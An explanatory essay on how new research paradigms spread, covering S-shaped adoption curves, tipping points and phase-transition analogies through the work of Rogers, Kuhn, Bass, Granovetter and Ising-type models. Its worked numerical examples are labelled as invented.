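# S-Curves, Tipping Points and Phase Transitions in the Spread of New Research Paradigms

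## Three curves and three kinds of sudden change

The diffusion of innovations is the spread of new ideas, practices and technologies through a population. It has been a research subject since the 1920s, when rural sociologists in the American Midwest began studying how farmers adopted new seed and equipment. Researchers most often draw it as an S-shaped curve. A few people adopt the innovation, then many do within a short time, and then the curve flattens because hardly anyone is left to adopt it.

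Historians of science also write of revolutions, in which one way of doing research displaces another. Physicists study phase transitions, such as the freezing of water, in which a whole system changes state as its temperature passes a particular value. Predictions about new research methods now use all of these ideas. A forecaster can go wrong with any of them by not first settling what quantity the curve plots and what "sudden" means.

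### What an adoption curve counts

The textbook account comes from the communication scholar Everett Rogers, whose *Diffusion of Innovations* (fifth edition, 2003; first published in 1962) plots the total number of people who have adopted an innovation against time. He wrote that most innovations produce an S-shaped curve, which is steep for some and gradual for others. *The Diffusion of the Legitimate and The Diffusion of Legitimacy* (2024), a sociology paper, uses the proportion of adopters instead of their number and attributes the shape to imitation, where the chance that someone adopts depends on how many others already have.

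An adoption curve plots, over time, the share of a population that has taken up something new. The count is cumulative, so a person who adopted in 2003 still counts in 2008. In an invented example, a new method reaches a community of 100 researchers around 2000, and its adoption follows the logistic curve, the best-known S-curve.

| Start of year | Adopters so far | New adopters in the year just ended |
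|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2 | – |
| 2001 | 4 | 2 |
| 2002 | 8 | 4 |
| 2003 | 17 | 9 |
| 2004 | 31 | 14 |
| 2005 | 50 | 19 |
| 2006 | 69 | 19 |
| 2007 | 83 | 14 |
| 2008 | 92 | 9 |
| 2009 | 96 | 4 |
| 2010 | 98 | 2 |

The middle column traces an S, and the right-hand column traces a hump. In 2008, 92 of the 100 researchers used the method, but somebody who saw only the right-hand column might conclude that it was dying. The hump peaks at the start of 2005, where the S is steepest. This is the inflection point, after which each year brings fewer new adopters than the last. A logistic curve has its inflection point at half its ceiling, the level at which it finally flattens. The ceiling here is 100 researchers, so the inflection point is at 50. If only 60 of them had any use for the method, it would be at 30.

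Loose vocabulary makes this harder. Rogers uses "rate of adoption" for the number of people who adopt in a given period and, three pages later, for the time a community needs to reach a given percentage. When a method spreads faster, the first figure goes up and the second goes down. People also often mistake the inflection point for a tipping point, which is a point at which a small change sends a population to a different lasting state. *Diffusion Theory*, an online guide to the subject, puts the tipping point at the inflection between the "early majority" and the "late majority" of adopters, and then at 10 to 25 percent of the population. Rogers puts the border between those two groups at 50 percent, so the two statements cannot both be right. In the invented community, the curve passes its halfway mark in 2005, but this is not a tipping point.

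Not every innovation completes its S-curve. Rogers opens his book with a public health campaign in Los Molinas, a Peruvian village of 200 families, where a health worker spent two years urging housewives to boil their drinking water. She won over eleven families, about 5 percent. Rogers judged that the practice never reached critical mass, the share of adopters above which further adoption sustains itself. He also describes a woman there who knew nothing about germs but boiled her water every morning because local custom prescribed "hot" water for the sick. In a survey of behaviour, she would count as an adopter, just like a neighbour whom the health worker had persuaded.

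People also stop using innovations they have adopted, which Rogers calls discontinuance. A curve of everyone who has ever tried a method can keep rising while the number who still use it falls.

### What a research paradigm is, and how to count its followers

It is harder to observe whether a scientist has taken up a new paradigm than whether water has boiled. The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn gave the word "paradigm" its modern use in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), where it means an achievement that a scientific community recognises and that supplies it, for a time, with model problems and solutions. Lavoisier's use of the balance in chemistry is one example. On Kuhn's account, scientists spend most of their time on "normal science", solving the kinds of puzzles the paradigm sets with the tools it provides. If enough troublesome puzzles go unsolved,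 the community loses confidence in the paradigm and enters a crisis. A revolution follows if a rival paradigm takes over.

Kuhn did not use the word "paradigm" consistently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, the philosopher Margaret Masterman criticised him for giving it so many meanings, and he responded in a postscript to the second edition. There he distinguished a narrow sense, a concrete solved problem that scientists copy, from a broad one, the whole set of beliefs, values and techniques that a community shares. People who forecast the spread of a "new paradigm" nearly always mean something like the broad sense, a shared set of methods, model problems and assumptions that guides work in a field.

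Kuhn held that an individual scientist switches paradigms all at once or not at all, though not necessarily in an instant, and he compared the switch to seeing an ambiguous drawing the other way round. Members of a scientific community convert a few at a time, so an outside observer sees "an increasing shift in the distribution of professional allegiances". The pace varied enormously in his examples. Copernicus made few converts for almost a century after his death, whereas few chemists took more than a decade to accept Lavoisier's theory. French resistance to the wave theory of light collapsed quickly once Fresnel had shown a white spot in the centre of a disc's shadow, a result that the theory seemed, absurdly, to require. A smooth adoption curve is therefore compatible with abrupt individual conversions, and the slope of the curve in one revolution is a poor guide to its slope in the next.

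Several of Kuhn's other remarks bear on measuring adoption. He quoted the physicist Max Planck's complaint that a new truth wins because its opponents die and a new generation grows up with it. If that is right, the share of adopters can climb from 40 to 90 percent without anyone changing their mind. Kuhn also allowed that a person who holds out after the whole profession has converted may, by that fact, have ceased to be a scientist. The final stretch to 100 percent is then partly a matter of definition, since the last resisters leave the population being counted. Kuhn guessed that a typical specialist community has perhaps a hundred members, so one person's decision moves the curve by a percentage point.

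Surveys of what scientists believe are rare, so researchers mostly rely on publication records. One proxy for adoption is the share of a field's papers that use a method, but this gives more weight to people who publish more. Suppose 10 researchers out of 100 use a new method and publish five papers a year each, while the other 90 publish one each without it. The method then appears in 50 of 140 papers, or 36 percent, although only 10 percent of the researchers have adopted it. The figure also mixes papers that rely on the method with papers that run it only as a comparison. Counting authors instead avoids this weighting problem, but a raw count doesn't show what share of the field has adopted the method. It also rises when teams get larger and includes coauthors who hold no view on the method, such as a colleague who supplied the samples.

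Citations are the oldest proxy. Kuhn suggested in his preface that a shift in the literature scientists cite might indicate a revolution. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) are more doubtful. In *A Semantic Geometry for Uncovering Paradigm Dynamics via Scientific Publications*, they argue that citations record attention and credit, and that scientists also cite out of convention, strategy or deference to authority. Their example is research on exoplanets, the planets of other stars. Its papers moved from the language of stellar physics to that of planet formation and habitability but kept citing the same foundational work on stars, so someone tracking only citations would have missed most of the change.

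Liu and colleagues' own method compares the wording of papers. They used a language model to turn the title and abstract of each of 668,979 astronomy publications into a position in a mathematical space, where texts on similar subjects lie close together. For each paper, they compared the works it cited with the later works that cited it. In 92.0 percent of cases, the earlier and later works resembled each other more than either resembled the paper between them, which suggests that the line of research carried on as before. Only 0.8 percent of papers stood between two bodies of work that had less in common with each other than with the paper itself. This method measures changing ideas more directly than a citation count does, but the sample leaves out papers with fewer than five citations, and so most failed attempts at a new direction. Liu and colleagues also say that they are measuring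 shifts within small areas of a field, well short of a discipline-wide revolution. They found that work that departs from its field gathers citations more slowly, so forecasters who rely on early counts will tend to underestimate it.

### Adoption, field size and performance

The discussion so far has been about how many people use something. People often use the size of a field or the performance of a technology as a proxy for this, but the three can change quite independently.

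Rogers gives the example of scurvy, which killed more sailors on long voyages than warfare did. In 1601 the English captain James Lancaster sailed for India with four ships and gave the men on one of them three teaspoonfuls of lemon juice a day. They stayed healthy. On the other three ships, 110 of 278 men had died by the halfway point. The British Navy adopted citrus juice in 1795, and the merchant marine followed in 1865. A chart of the best available treatment would therefore jump in 1601, but a chart of its use in the Navy would stay flat for nearly two more centuries.

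The same can happen within a few years. In an invented field, some researchers take up a new method for classifying images of cells.

| Year | Accuracy of the method | Researchers in the field | Share using the method | Number using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 500 | 4% | 20 |
| 2 | 61% | 550 | 7% | 39 |
| 3 | 62% | 605 | 12% | 73 |
| 4 | 85% | 665 | 19% | 126 |
| 5 | 86% | 730 | 28% | 204 |
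| 6 | 87% | 800 | 39% | 312 |

Accuracy jumps by 23 points in year 4. The field grows by about a tenth every year, and adoption rises smoothly along the lower part of an S-curve, perhaps because people need time to retrain and finish existing work. A headline about a "sudden breakthrough" would be true only of the accuracy column. Anyone who predicted a sudden rush of users from it would have been wrong, at least over these six years.

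Adoption can also jump while accuracy improves steadily. Suppose accuracy rises from 78 to 79 to 80 percent over three years, and hospitals refuse to use anything below 80. Adoption may then jump in the third year, even though accuracy rose by only one point.

A new method's share of users can also rise because the field grows, without any established researcher switching to it. Suppose 50 of a field's 500 researchers use a new method, and 500 newcomers arrive who all use it. The share of users rises from 10 percent to 55 percent, though none of the original 450 holdouts has switched. That hardly matters for predicting what the field's next paper will look like, but it makes the 55 percent close to worthless as evidence of whether established scientists find the new approach convincing.

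### What "sudden" can mean

The terms for abrupt change are used even less clearly than the terms for growth. Krueger, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations*, surveyed almost 90,000 articles on tipping points, phase transitions and related ideas, and complain that people use the terms loosely and interchangeably. Readers then assume that such changes are always abrupt and permanent. Neither is always true in physics. When a magnet cools through what physicists call a critical transition, its magnetisation grows continuously from zero. Water freezes abruptly, but the change is reversible because the ice can melt.

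When people call a change in research methods "sudden", they can mean at least three different things. The mildest claim is that the change was fast. If the table of 100 researchers covered ten months instead of ten years, the curve would be very steep but still an S. Adoption would still pass through every intermediate value, and no month would differ in kind from the months around it.

A stronger claim is that a small change in conditions set off a large jump, and "tipping point" ought to mean this. Lamberson and Page (2012), in *Tipping Points*, define it as a discontinuity between a system's present and future states. They distinguish a direct tip, in which a gradual change in one variable leads to a jump in that same variable, from a contextual tip, in which it leads to a jump in another. If a method supported by 19 percent of a field would sink back to 5 percent, but with 21 percent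 would go on to 80, the tip is direct. If the cost of an experiment falls gradually from $101 to $99 and the share of laboratories that run it jumps from 10 percent to 70, the tip is contextual. Lamberson and Page think writers pay too much attention to direct tips, since a contextual tip often makes a direct one possible. Their example is a state where human rights deteriorate until an uprising could succeed.

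Definitions of a tipping point differ on whether the new state has to last. *Social tipping points*, a handbook chapter, includes difficulty of reversal in its definition, while Lamberson and Page's definition requires only a discontinuity. A forecast needs separate evidence that a change will be sudden and that it will last, because a field might rush into a method and rush out again when the next one appears.

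A large effect is not enough to show a tipping point, either. The Navy took up citrus juice abruptly, but the cause was also large, because the Admiralty had decided for the whole fleet.

The third claim is only that a measured series departs from its earlier trend, in either level or slope. A field that gained 3 percentage points of adoption a year and now gains 9 has a break in its trend, even though its level hasn't jumped. A break can also come from a change in the database rather than in what scientists do. Suppose a database covers 1,000 journal papers a year, 80 of which use a certain method, and then adds 500 conference papers, 145 of which use it. The method's share rises from 8 percent to 15 percent.

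### The same series in decades and in quarters

How abrupt a change looks depends on how often someone measures it. In the earlier example of 100 researchers, an observer who counts adopters every ten years finds 2 in 2000 and 98 in 2010, and might reasonably report a revolution. In yearly counts, the largest increase is 19. In quarterly counts, the number of adopters goes from 50 to 55, 60, 65 and 69 over the course of 2005, and no quarter in the series adds more than 5. Much of the drama in accounts of past revolutions may come from long intervals like the ten-year one, since a textbook that gives each decade a paragraph has little room for the years when a community was evenly divided.

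Coarse data can also make a real jump look gradual. If adoption jumps from 20 to 80 percent on the first of July, the yearly averages are 20, 50 and 80 percent, which looks like steady growth. A five-year moving average would spread the jump over about five years. Even without averaging, publication spreads out a jump, because papers begun in the same month come out at very different times. A smooth publication record is therefore weak evidence against a tipping point, just as a jagged ten-year record is weak evidence for one.

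Finer measurement helps only up to a point, because every adoption curve looks like a series of steps at a fine enough scale. In a community of a hundred, daily figures would show long stretches with no change and then one person changing sides.

The questions a forecaster should ask therefore depend on which kind of change is being claimed. For a fast but continuous rise, the forecaster should ask how steep the curve is and where its ceiling lies, because those two numbers determine nearly everything that follows. For a tipping point, the forecaster should ask which condition has to change, how far it still has to go, and whether reversing it would undo the effect. For a break in a trend, the forecaster should ask two questions that people often skip: what happened on that date, and whether it affected the scientists or the way they were counted.

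## How S-shaped adoption curves arise in theory

The French sociologist Gabriel Tarde described the S-shaped pattern in *The Laws of Imitation* (1890) and attributed it to people copying one another, but he had no equation for it. In 1943 the rural sociologists Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross published a study of how Iowa farmers took up hybrid seed corn. Drawing on interviews with the farmers, they reported a complicated mixture of practical circumstances and personal considerations.

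The economist Zvi Griliches studied the same crop but set most of those complications aside. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted logistic curves to the records of American states and farming districts, reducing each area's history to three numbers: when adoption began, how steep the curve was and where its ceiling lay. He argued that economic factors explained most of the differences, and that sociological variables "tend to cancel themselves out" in the long run. Rural sociologists objected strongly. Griliches replied that a farmer's existing practices and beliefs affect both how profitable a new seed is and how profitable it looks, so the two explanations were compatible. The economic historian Paul David (2003), in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, regards this reply as something of a retreat that stretched "profitability" to cover everything.

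Griliches chose the logistic curve because it was convenient and fitted well, and he gave no theoretical reason for it. He later wrote that the paper treated time as "essentially exogenous", meaning that the curve described how adoption rose over the years but did not explain why.

In a 1961 study of 12 innovations in four industries, Edwin Mansfield assumed that the proportion of remaining firms that adopt an innovation in a given period depends on its profitability, its cost and how many firms have already adopted it. With some simplification, this assumption leads to the S-shaped logistic curve. According to *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation* (Metcalfe, 2005), profitability and cost typically accounted for nine tenths of the variation in how fast the innovations spread.

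Rogers (1962) mainly synthesized existing research, bringing scattered studies of farmers, doctors and villagers together as one subject and sorting adopters into five categories by how early they adopted. Frank Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, turned the theory into a tool for forecasting sales. He tested a growth model on historical data for eleven consumer durables and reported that it predicted the size and date of the sales peak well.

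### The logistic equation

The equation for logistic growth is

dx/dt = r x (1 − x/K)

where x is the number of people who have adopted by time t, dx/dt is the speed at which that number is growing, and K is the ceiling. The constant r is the growth rate at the very beginning, when almost everyone has yet to adopt. If r is 0.8 a year, ten adopters in a huge population bring in new ones at a rate of eight a year. The bracket is the share of the ceiling that remains unfilled. It starts near 1 and falls to 0, so it hardly matters at first and eventually stops growth altogether.

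The usual explanation is contagion, in which people adopt through contact with someone who already has. If people meet at random, only meetings between an adopter and a holdout can lead to a new adoption. These meetings are rare at the start, when there are few adopters, and at the end, when there are few holdouts. They are most common when half the population has adopted, so the curve is steepest there.

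To find the curve itself, let u stand for x/K, the fraction of the ceiling reached. The equation becomes du/dt = r u (1 − u), or, with everything about u on one side,

du / [u (1 − u)] = r dt

The left side equals du/u + du/(1 − u), and integrating both sides gives

ln [u / (1 − u)] = r (t − m)

where ln is the natural logarithm and m is the date at which u reaches one half. Solving for x gives the logistic curve:

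x = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

The middle equation is the most useful for judging the speed of adoption. As adoption rises from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling, u/(1 − u) rises from 1/9 to 9, and its logarithm from −2.2 to +2.2. The right-hand side must therefore increase by 4.4, which takes 4.4/r years. The invented community of 100 researchers in the previous section has r = 0.8, so it needs 5.5 years to go from 10 adopters to 90. A community with r = 0.2 would need 22 years.

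### The Bass model

A logistic curve can never start from zero, since with no adopters there is nobody to copy. The Bass model gets round this by adding a second influence:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, so the ceiling is 1. The first bracket is the rate at which each remaining person adopts. Its first term, p, is constant and covers advertising, news and the innovation's appeal. The second, qF, grows with the number of previous adopters, so q measures imitation. If p is zero, the equation is the logistic again. *New Product Diffusion with Influentials and Imitators* (Van den Bulte and Joshi, 2005) notes that several people published this model before Bass, including Taga and Isii in statistics in 1959 and the sociologist James Coleman in 1964.

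Take p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 a year. At launch, holdouts adopt at a rate of 3 percent a year. Once half the eventual adopters are in, the rate for those who remain is 0.03 + 0.19, or 22 percent. Multiplying out the equation gives the speed of new adoption as

p + (q − p)F − qF²

This rises and then falls as F increases, and it peaks at F = (q − p)/2q. With these numbers, that is 0.35/0.76, so 46 percent have adopted at the peak. The date comes from the solution of the equation, which for a launch at time zero is

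F = [1 − e^(−(p+q)t)] / [1 + (q/p) e^(−(p+q)t)]

Setting F to its value at the peak gives t = ln(q/p)/(p + q), which is 2.54/0.41, or about 6.2 years. At that point, new adopters arrive at a rate of 11 percent of the eventual total per year. If p were larger than q, the peak would come at the start and the curve would not be S-shaped.

Marketing writers often call p the coefficient of innovation and q the coefficient of imitation. Everybody in the model responds to both influences, as Van den Bulte and Joshi explain, although Bass's own terms, "innovators" and "imitators", suggest two kinds of people. Only people who adopt at the moment of launch cannot have been influenced by imitation. In the example above, the constant influence p accounts for about 21 percent of all adoptions, and these are spread from the first year to the last, so even someone who adopts in year nine may not be copying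 anybody.

Van den Bulte and Joshi also worked out what happens if there really are two groups, "influentials", who follow new developments, and imitators, who wait for others. New adoption can then rise, dip and rise again, even if the product doesn't change, because nearly all the influentials have adopted before many imitators start. A forecaster who sees interest in a new method fall after a promising start could be seeing the end of its spread or a lull between the two groups, and can't tell which from the total alone.

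### S-curves without contagion

David thought that many people who delay adopting an innovation are right to do so. Griliches, Mansfield and their sociologist critics had all assumed, mistakenly in his view, that the innovation was better than the old way for everyone from the first day. If that were true, anyone who delayed would have to be ignorant or slow to be convinced, and the spread of information would be the natural explanation for the curve.

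David's case was the mechanical reaper in the American Midwest before the Civil War. A reaper saved labour at harvest but cost the same whatever the size of a farmer's wheat field, so it paid only above a certain acreage. Farmers with a lot of grain bought one first. The others could know all about the machine and still sensibly refuse it until the relative costs of labour and machinery shifted and the reaper improved. These changes lowered the break-even acreage, making a reaper worthwhile for one group of farmers after another. David calls this a "moving equilibrium", since at every moment each farmer is making the best choice for his own farm.

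Independent decisions to adopt can closely imitate contagion. In an invented example, a hundred laboratories all hear of a new instrument on the same day, and each decides whether to buy it without regard to the others. The instrument pays for itself only in a laboratory that processes enough samples a year. Its price halves every year, and so does the number of samples a laboratory must process annually to break even.

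| Year | Samples needed to break even | Laboratories with at least that many |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,400 | 2 |
| 1 | 3,200 | 6 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 20 |
| 3 | 800 | 50 |
| 4 | 400 | 80 |
| 5 | 200 | 94 |
| 6 | 100 | 98 |

Apart from rounding, the last column is a perfect logistic curve. Very large and very small laboratories are rare, so as the price falls steadily, few laboratories adopt at first, many adopt in the middle, and few are left to adopt at the end. The steepness depends on how fast the price falls and how similar the laboratories are in size. As David notes, the slope in this model does not indicate how profitable the innovation is, which is what Griliches and Mansfield had used it to study. Rising quality at a constant price has the same effect as a falling price.

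The other route is learning. Here people know that the innovation exists but want to see how it works out for others before they try it. Young (2006), in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, models this with Bayesian updating, in which a person's estimate is a weighted average of an initial belief and the results seen so far. Suppose a new method is really 1 point more accurate than the old one. A sceptic starts out thinking it is 2 points worse, and holds this belief as firmly as if she had already seen ten results. After n typical results, her estimate of the gain is

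(n × 1 − 10 × 2) / (n + 10)

which becomes positive once n passes 20. A colleague whose doubts are three times as firm needs 60. A few optimists adopt without any evidence, their results persuade the mild sceptics, and the mild sceptics' results persuade the stubborn ones. Depending on how doubts are distributed, the total can trace an S or stall partway up.

When people adopt by learning, earlier adopters still influence them, but only through their results. A run of bad results would therefore stop a useless method that could have spread by contagion.

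### One shape, several causes

A forecaster can't infer the cause of an S-curve from its shape. David shows that models with different mechanisms produce the same logistic curve, and he adds one in which nobody changes their mind or buys anything they previously refused. In that model, firms with a cheaper production method earn more profit, reinvest it and grow faster than others, so the method's share of output follows a logistic curve. The research equivalent would be a method whose users win more grants and train more students.

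Metcalfe's history of the subject describes another cause. Between the world wars, the economists Simon Kuznets and Arthur Burns studied the output of whole industries and found that growth rates tend to fall as industries age. Their chief explanation was that the founding invention leaves room for many improvements, each less important than the last. This would explain an S-curve in the size of an industry without relying on imitators or holdouts.

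The inference also fails in the other direction, because a process can be logistic without tracing a logistic curve. Metcalfe gives the example of a ceiling that keeps rising during adoption. David raises the problem of which population to count. Hybrid corn reached some regions years after others, so a national curve would be flatter than the curve for any one state. Suppose five research fields of equal size each follow a logistic curve with r = 0.8, and each starts two years after the one before. Each field goes from 10 to 90 percent adoption in 5.5 years, but the combined curve takes about 9.4 years. Fitting a single logistic to the combined curve would give an r of about 0.47, well below the 0.8 of every field.

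It matters which mechanism produced the curve because the mechanisms imply different futures. Suppose the price of the instrument stops falling in year 2, when 20 laboratories have it. The record up to that point would look the same under either mechanism, but adoption would then stop at 20 if differing needs produced the curve and continue to the ceiling if contagion did.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

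To tell the mechanisms apart, Young worked out which adoption patterns each one rules out, even when people's susceptibility, stubbornness or slowness varies in almost any way. For example, if people adopt independently and merely procrastinate, new adoption is highest on the first day and falls from then on, so delay alone cannot explain a curve that accelerates at any point.

Young proved a less obvious result about contagion, that the relative growth rate of adoption always falls. This rate is the number of new adopters in a period divided by the number of existing ones. It falls because each adopter has fewer holdouts left to influence, and the most susceptible people adopt first. If adoption goes from 2 percent to 3, then 5, then 10, the relative growth rate rises from 50 percent to 67 and then 100, and no mixture of susceptible and resistant people can produce that by contagion alone.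 In a later draft of the same paper, published in 2009, Young derives a second restriction, that adoption by contagion cannot accelerate once half the population has adopted.

Social influence models have neither restriction. In them, people adopt once enough others have, and how many is enough varies from person to person. Each new adopter can therefore set off more conversions than the last. Young shows that if people who need very few prior adopters are rarer than those who need slightly more, new adoption either slows at the start or grows by an ever larger percentage.

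Learning produces a different adoption curve. If people weigh all the results accumulated since the beginning, the rate of new adoption must fall at first, whatever the distribution of beliefs. Fewer of the initial optimists are left to adopt, and the few people who have adopted have not had time to produce much evidence. Adoption can accelerate rapidly later.

| Mechanism | New adoption at the very start | Relative growth rate early on | New adoption after the halfway point |
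|---|---|---|---|
| Contagion | May rise or fall | Always falls | Cannot rise |
| Social influence | May rise or fall | May rise | May rise |
| Learning from all past results | Always falls | May rise after the slow start | May rise |
| Falling price or rising quality | No restriction | No restriction | No restriction |

The last row has no predictions because some combination of a falling price and differing needs can produce any rising curve. To test that explanation, a forecaster needs separate data on the price or the needs.

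These differences are easy to miss by eye. Young plots a Bass curve beside one that follows the equation dx/dt = x^1.2 (1 − x), starting from 1 percent, and the two look like the same S-curve. But as adoption rises from 1 percent to 17 percent, the relative growth rate falls from 99 percent to 64 percent on the Bass curve and rises from 39 percent to 58 percent on the other. Social influence can produce the second curve, but contagion can't.

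Most of the predictions have exceptions. Learning doesn't have to start slowly if results arrive in batches, as they do for farmers who see one harvest a year, and Young thinks this could reconcile learning with the rapid early acceleration of hybrid corn. If people look only at how current users are doing and forget older results, his equation for learning becomes the one for social influence. The rule about contagion assumes that each person's susceptibility stays constant, but new research methods usually get easier to use over time, so they could spread by contagion with a rising growth rate.

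Small numbers are a more basic obstacle. Young's results describe the average path of a very large population that mixes at random, whereas specialist research communities are small and don't mix at random. In the community of 100 researchers, adoption follows an exact logistic curve, on which the relative growth rate falls from 118 percent to 112 to 102. Rounding to whole people gives yearly counts of 2, 4, 8 and 17, so the rate appears to rise from 100 percent to 113 in the third year, which should rule out contagion. Young says that his method is no substitute for good data on individuals, and for a field of this size a forecaster would learn more by asking the 17 adopters what persuaded them.

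## Threshold models and the analogy with phase transitions

Social influence models give each person a threshold, the share of others who must adopt before that person will. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) worked out how the thresholds of a group's members determine the group's behavior, using a riot as his main example.

In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, one person will riot whatever the others do, so his threshold is 0. A second will join once one person is rioting, a third once two are, and so on up to a threshold of 99. The instigator breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins him, that brings in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would join the instigator. The average threshold would rise from 49.50 to 49.51, and the riot would shrink from 100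 people to one.

Granovetter imagined newspapers describing the first case as a crowd of radicals and the second as a demented troublemaker watched by solid citizens. His point was that a group's behaviour is poor evidence of what its members want. A research method that only one laboratory uses may be worthless, or it might need only one more willing adopter to spread through the field.

The share of people participating in the next period equals the share whose thresholds are no higher than the share participating now. Repeating this calculation until nothing changes gives the final outcome. Granovetter applied this rule to 100 people whose thresholds follow a normal distribution with a mean of 25, and varied only the standard deviation. As it rose towards 12.2, the final number of rioters increased gradually to about six. Just past 12.2, the number jumped to nearly 100. A wider spread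 means more people have low thresholds, and at 12.2 there are just enough of them for the riot to keep growing.

Chance can have the same effect as a change in the spread of thresholds. Granovetter supposed that crowds of 100 form at random in a city where thresholds are evenly spread from 0 to 99 percent. About 37 percent of the crowds contain no instigator, and another 14 percent contain one instigator but nobody with a threshold of 1 percent. So about half the crowds produce at most one rioter, although everyone would riot in a crowd with exactly the same distribution of thresholds as the city.

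This fragility depends partly on people applying their thresholds exactly. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko 2020) let people make mistakes, at an average rate of 3 percent, and drop out after joining. It used Granovetter's critical case, in which thresholds have a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. With exact thresholds, about a quarter of groups of 100 reached nearly full participation and the rest stalled. With mistakes, all of them reached it within about 25 rounds, because someone eventually joined before their threshold was met and the cascade could continue. Groups of 1,000 needed ten rounds, but groups of ten were still unpredictable after 100 rounds. In groups with far too few instigators, mistakes made outcomes less predictable, because they sometimes set off a cascade that could not have happened with exact thresholds.

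### Resistance to switching

Granovetter took the threshold idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who had used it to study when residents leave a neighbourhood as its racial composition changes. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, Schelling also applied similar reasoning to faculty seminars and pick-up volleyball games. His main finding was that the same preferences may support several stable levels of participation. For example, forty people may keep attending a seminar because forty attend, but they would stay away if it drew only five.

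The economist W. Brian Arthur reached a similar conclusion about competing technologies in a 1983 paper on "increasing returns", meaning that a technology becomes more attractive as more people use it. Small events early on can then lock a population into one technology.

Loch and Huberman (1999), in *A Punctuated-Equilibrium Model of Technology Diffusion*, added steady improvement in both the old and the new technology. In their model, users choose between the two repeatedly, and each technology is more useful when others use it too. The population has two stable states, each with one technology as the standard, and shifts between them suddenly. The better technology does not always win, and when it does, the date depends on how fast both improve and how strongly the population resists switching. Adoption may come before the new technology has caught up in performance if resistance is low,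 or well after if it is high.

Suppose a new method starts 10 points behind the old one in accuracy and closes the gap by 2 points a year, so it draws level in year 5. Suppose also that sharing software, data and referees with the majority is worth another 6 points. A researcher acting alone then has no reason to switch until year 8, even if the whole field would have been better off moving in year 6. A forecaster who expects adoption when the two methods perform equally would be three years early.

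### Transitions in water and magnets

Physicists describe a phase transition with an order parameter, which measures the collective state of the system, and a control parameter, which is the condition that drives the change. When water freezes, density can serve as the order parameter, and temperature is the control parameter.

Water's density changes abruptly when it freezes. As water loses heat at 0°C, its temperature stays constant while ice forms, and the water that freezes goes from the density of liquid to that of ice without passing through the densities in between.

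The Ising model is the standard description of the continuous transition in magnets. It treats each atom as a tiny magnet, or "spin", that points up or down. Neighbouring spins tend to align, while heat flips them at random. In hot iron, the heat keeps about as many spins pointing up as down, so the magnetisation is zero. As the iron cools below a particular temperature, the Curie temperature, more spins point one way than the other and the magnetisation grows from zero.

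The word "critical" can cause confusion. Krueger and colleagues explain that in physics a critical point marks a continuous transition, whereas writers on tipping points use "critical transition" for an abrupt one. For water, the critical point is the temperature and pressure at which the abrupt change between liquid and gas disappears.

Magnetisation can also jump when the control parameter is an outside magnetic field instead of temperature. Take a piece of iron below its Curie temperature with its spins pointing down, and slowly apply an upward field. The spins stay down at first, then flip. When the field weakens again, they stay up until it is fairly strong in the opposite direction. This dependence on history, in which a change happens at one value of the control parameter and reverses at another, is called hysteresis, and it lets magnets store information. It is the closest analogy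 in physics to the spread of an innovation, where a slowly changing outside influence acts on many potential adopters who also influence one another.

### Adoption as a magnet in a changing field

Michard and Bouchaud (2005), in *Theory of collective opinion shifts*, applied a version called the random-field Ising model to human choices. Physicists developed it for impure magnets, where each spin feels a slightly different local pull. Michard and Bouchaud's people choose between two options, which count as +1 for adopting and −1 for not adopting. Three influences add up:

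- The person's private inclination, φ, is positive for enthusiasts and negative for sceptics, and it stays fixed.
- The common attraction of the innovation, F, is the same for everyone and changes slowly, for example as the price falls. (It has nothing to do with the F in the Bass model, which was a share of adopters.)
- Imitation contributes J × O. O is the average of everybody's choices, from −1 when nobody has adopted to +1 when everybody has, and J is the imitation strength.

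A person adopts if φ + F + JO is greater than zero. The holdouts are therefore the people whose inclination is no higher than −F − JO. Let R(z) stand for the share of people with an inclination of z or less, so that the share of holdouts is R(−F − JO). Since O is the share of adopters minus the share of holdouts,

O = 1 − 2R(−F − JO)

O appears on both sides of the equation because people's choices depend on the average of those same choices. A solution is a level of adoption that gives no one who sees it a reason to change their choice.

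This is a threshold model in different notation. If s is the share of adopters, then O = 2s − 1, and the condition for adopting becomes

s > 1/2 − (F + φ)/(2J)

The right-hand side is the person's threshold. With J = 1 and F = 0, a person with an inclination of 0.5 adopts once 25 percent of the others have, and a person with an inclination of −0.5 adopts once 75 percent have. If F rises to 0.2, every threshold falls by 10 percentage points. *Crises and collective socio-economic phenomena* (Bouchaud, 2012) shows that Granovetter's model is the special case where J is 1/2 and F stays at −1/2. If J is zero, nobody is influenced by anyone else's choice, and the model becomes the "moving equilibrium" that David described for reapers.

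### A worked case

Suppose inclinations follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Without imitation, adoption rises smoothly with F, and fastest at F = 0, where half the population has adopted.

With imitation, each convert brings in others. One more adopter among N people raises O by 2/N and everyone's total incentive by 2J/N, which converts those who were within 2J/N of adopting. At the midpoint there are about 0.399N people per unit of inclination, so each convert brings in an average of 0.798J more. If J is 0.6, one convert brings in 0.48 others on average, they bring in another 0.23, and so on. Including the first convert, the total is 1/(1 − 0.48), or about 1.9. Imitation of this strength therefore makes the steepest part of the curve about 1.9 times as steep as it would be without it.

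When J reaches 1/0.798, or about 1.25, each convert brings in one more, and the series never dies out. This is the critical imitation strength. (Bouchaud's review prints a figure of about 2.5, but the condition that he gives for the critical point yields 1.25.)

| Imitation strength J | Steepest slope, compared with no imitation | What happens as F rises |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Adoption goes from 10 to 90 percent while F rises by 2.56 |
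| 0.6 | 1.9 | The same, while F rises by 1.60 |
| 1.0 | 4.9 | The same, while F rises by 0.96 |
| 1.2 | 23.5 | The same, while F rises by 0.64 |
| 1.5 | – | Adoption jumps from 27 to 90 percent at F = 0.08 |
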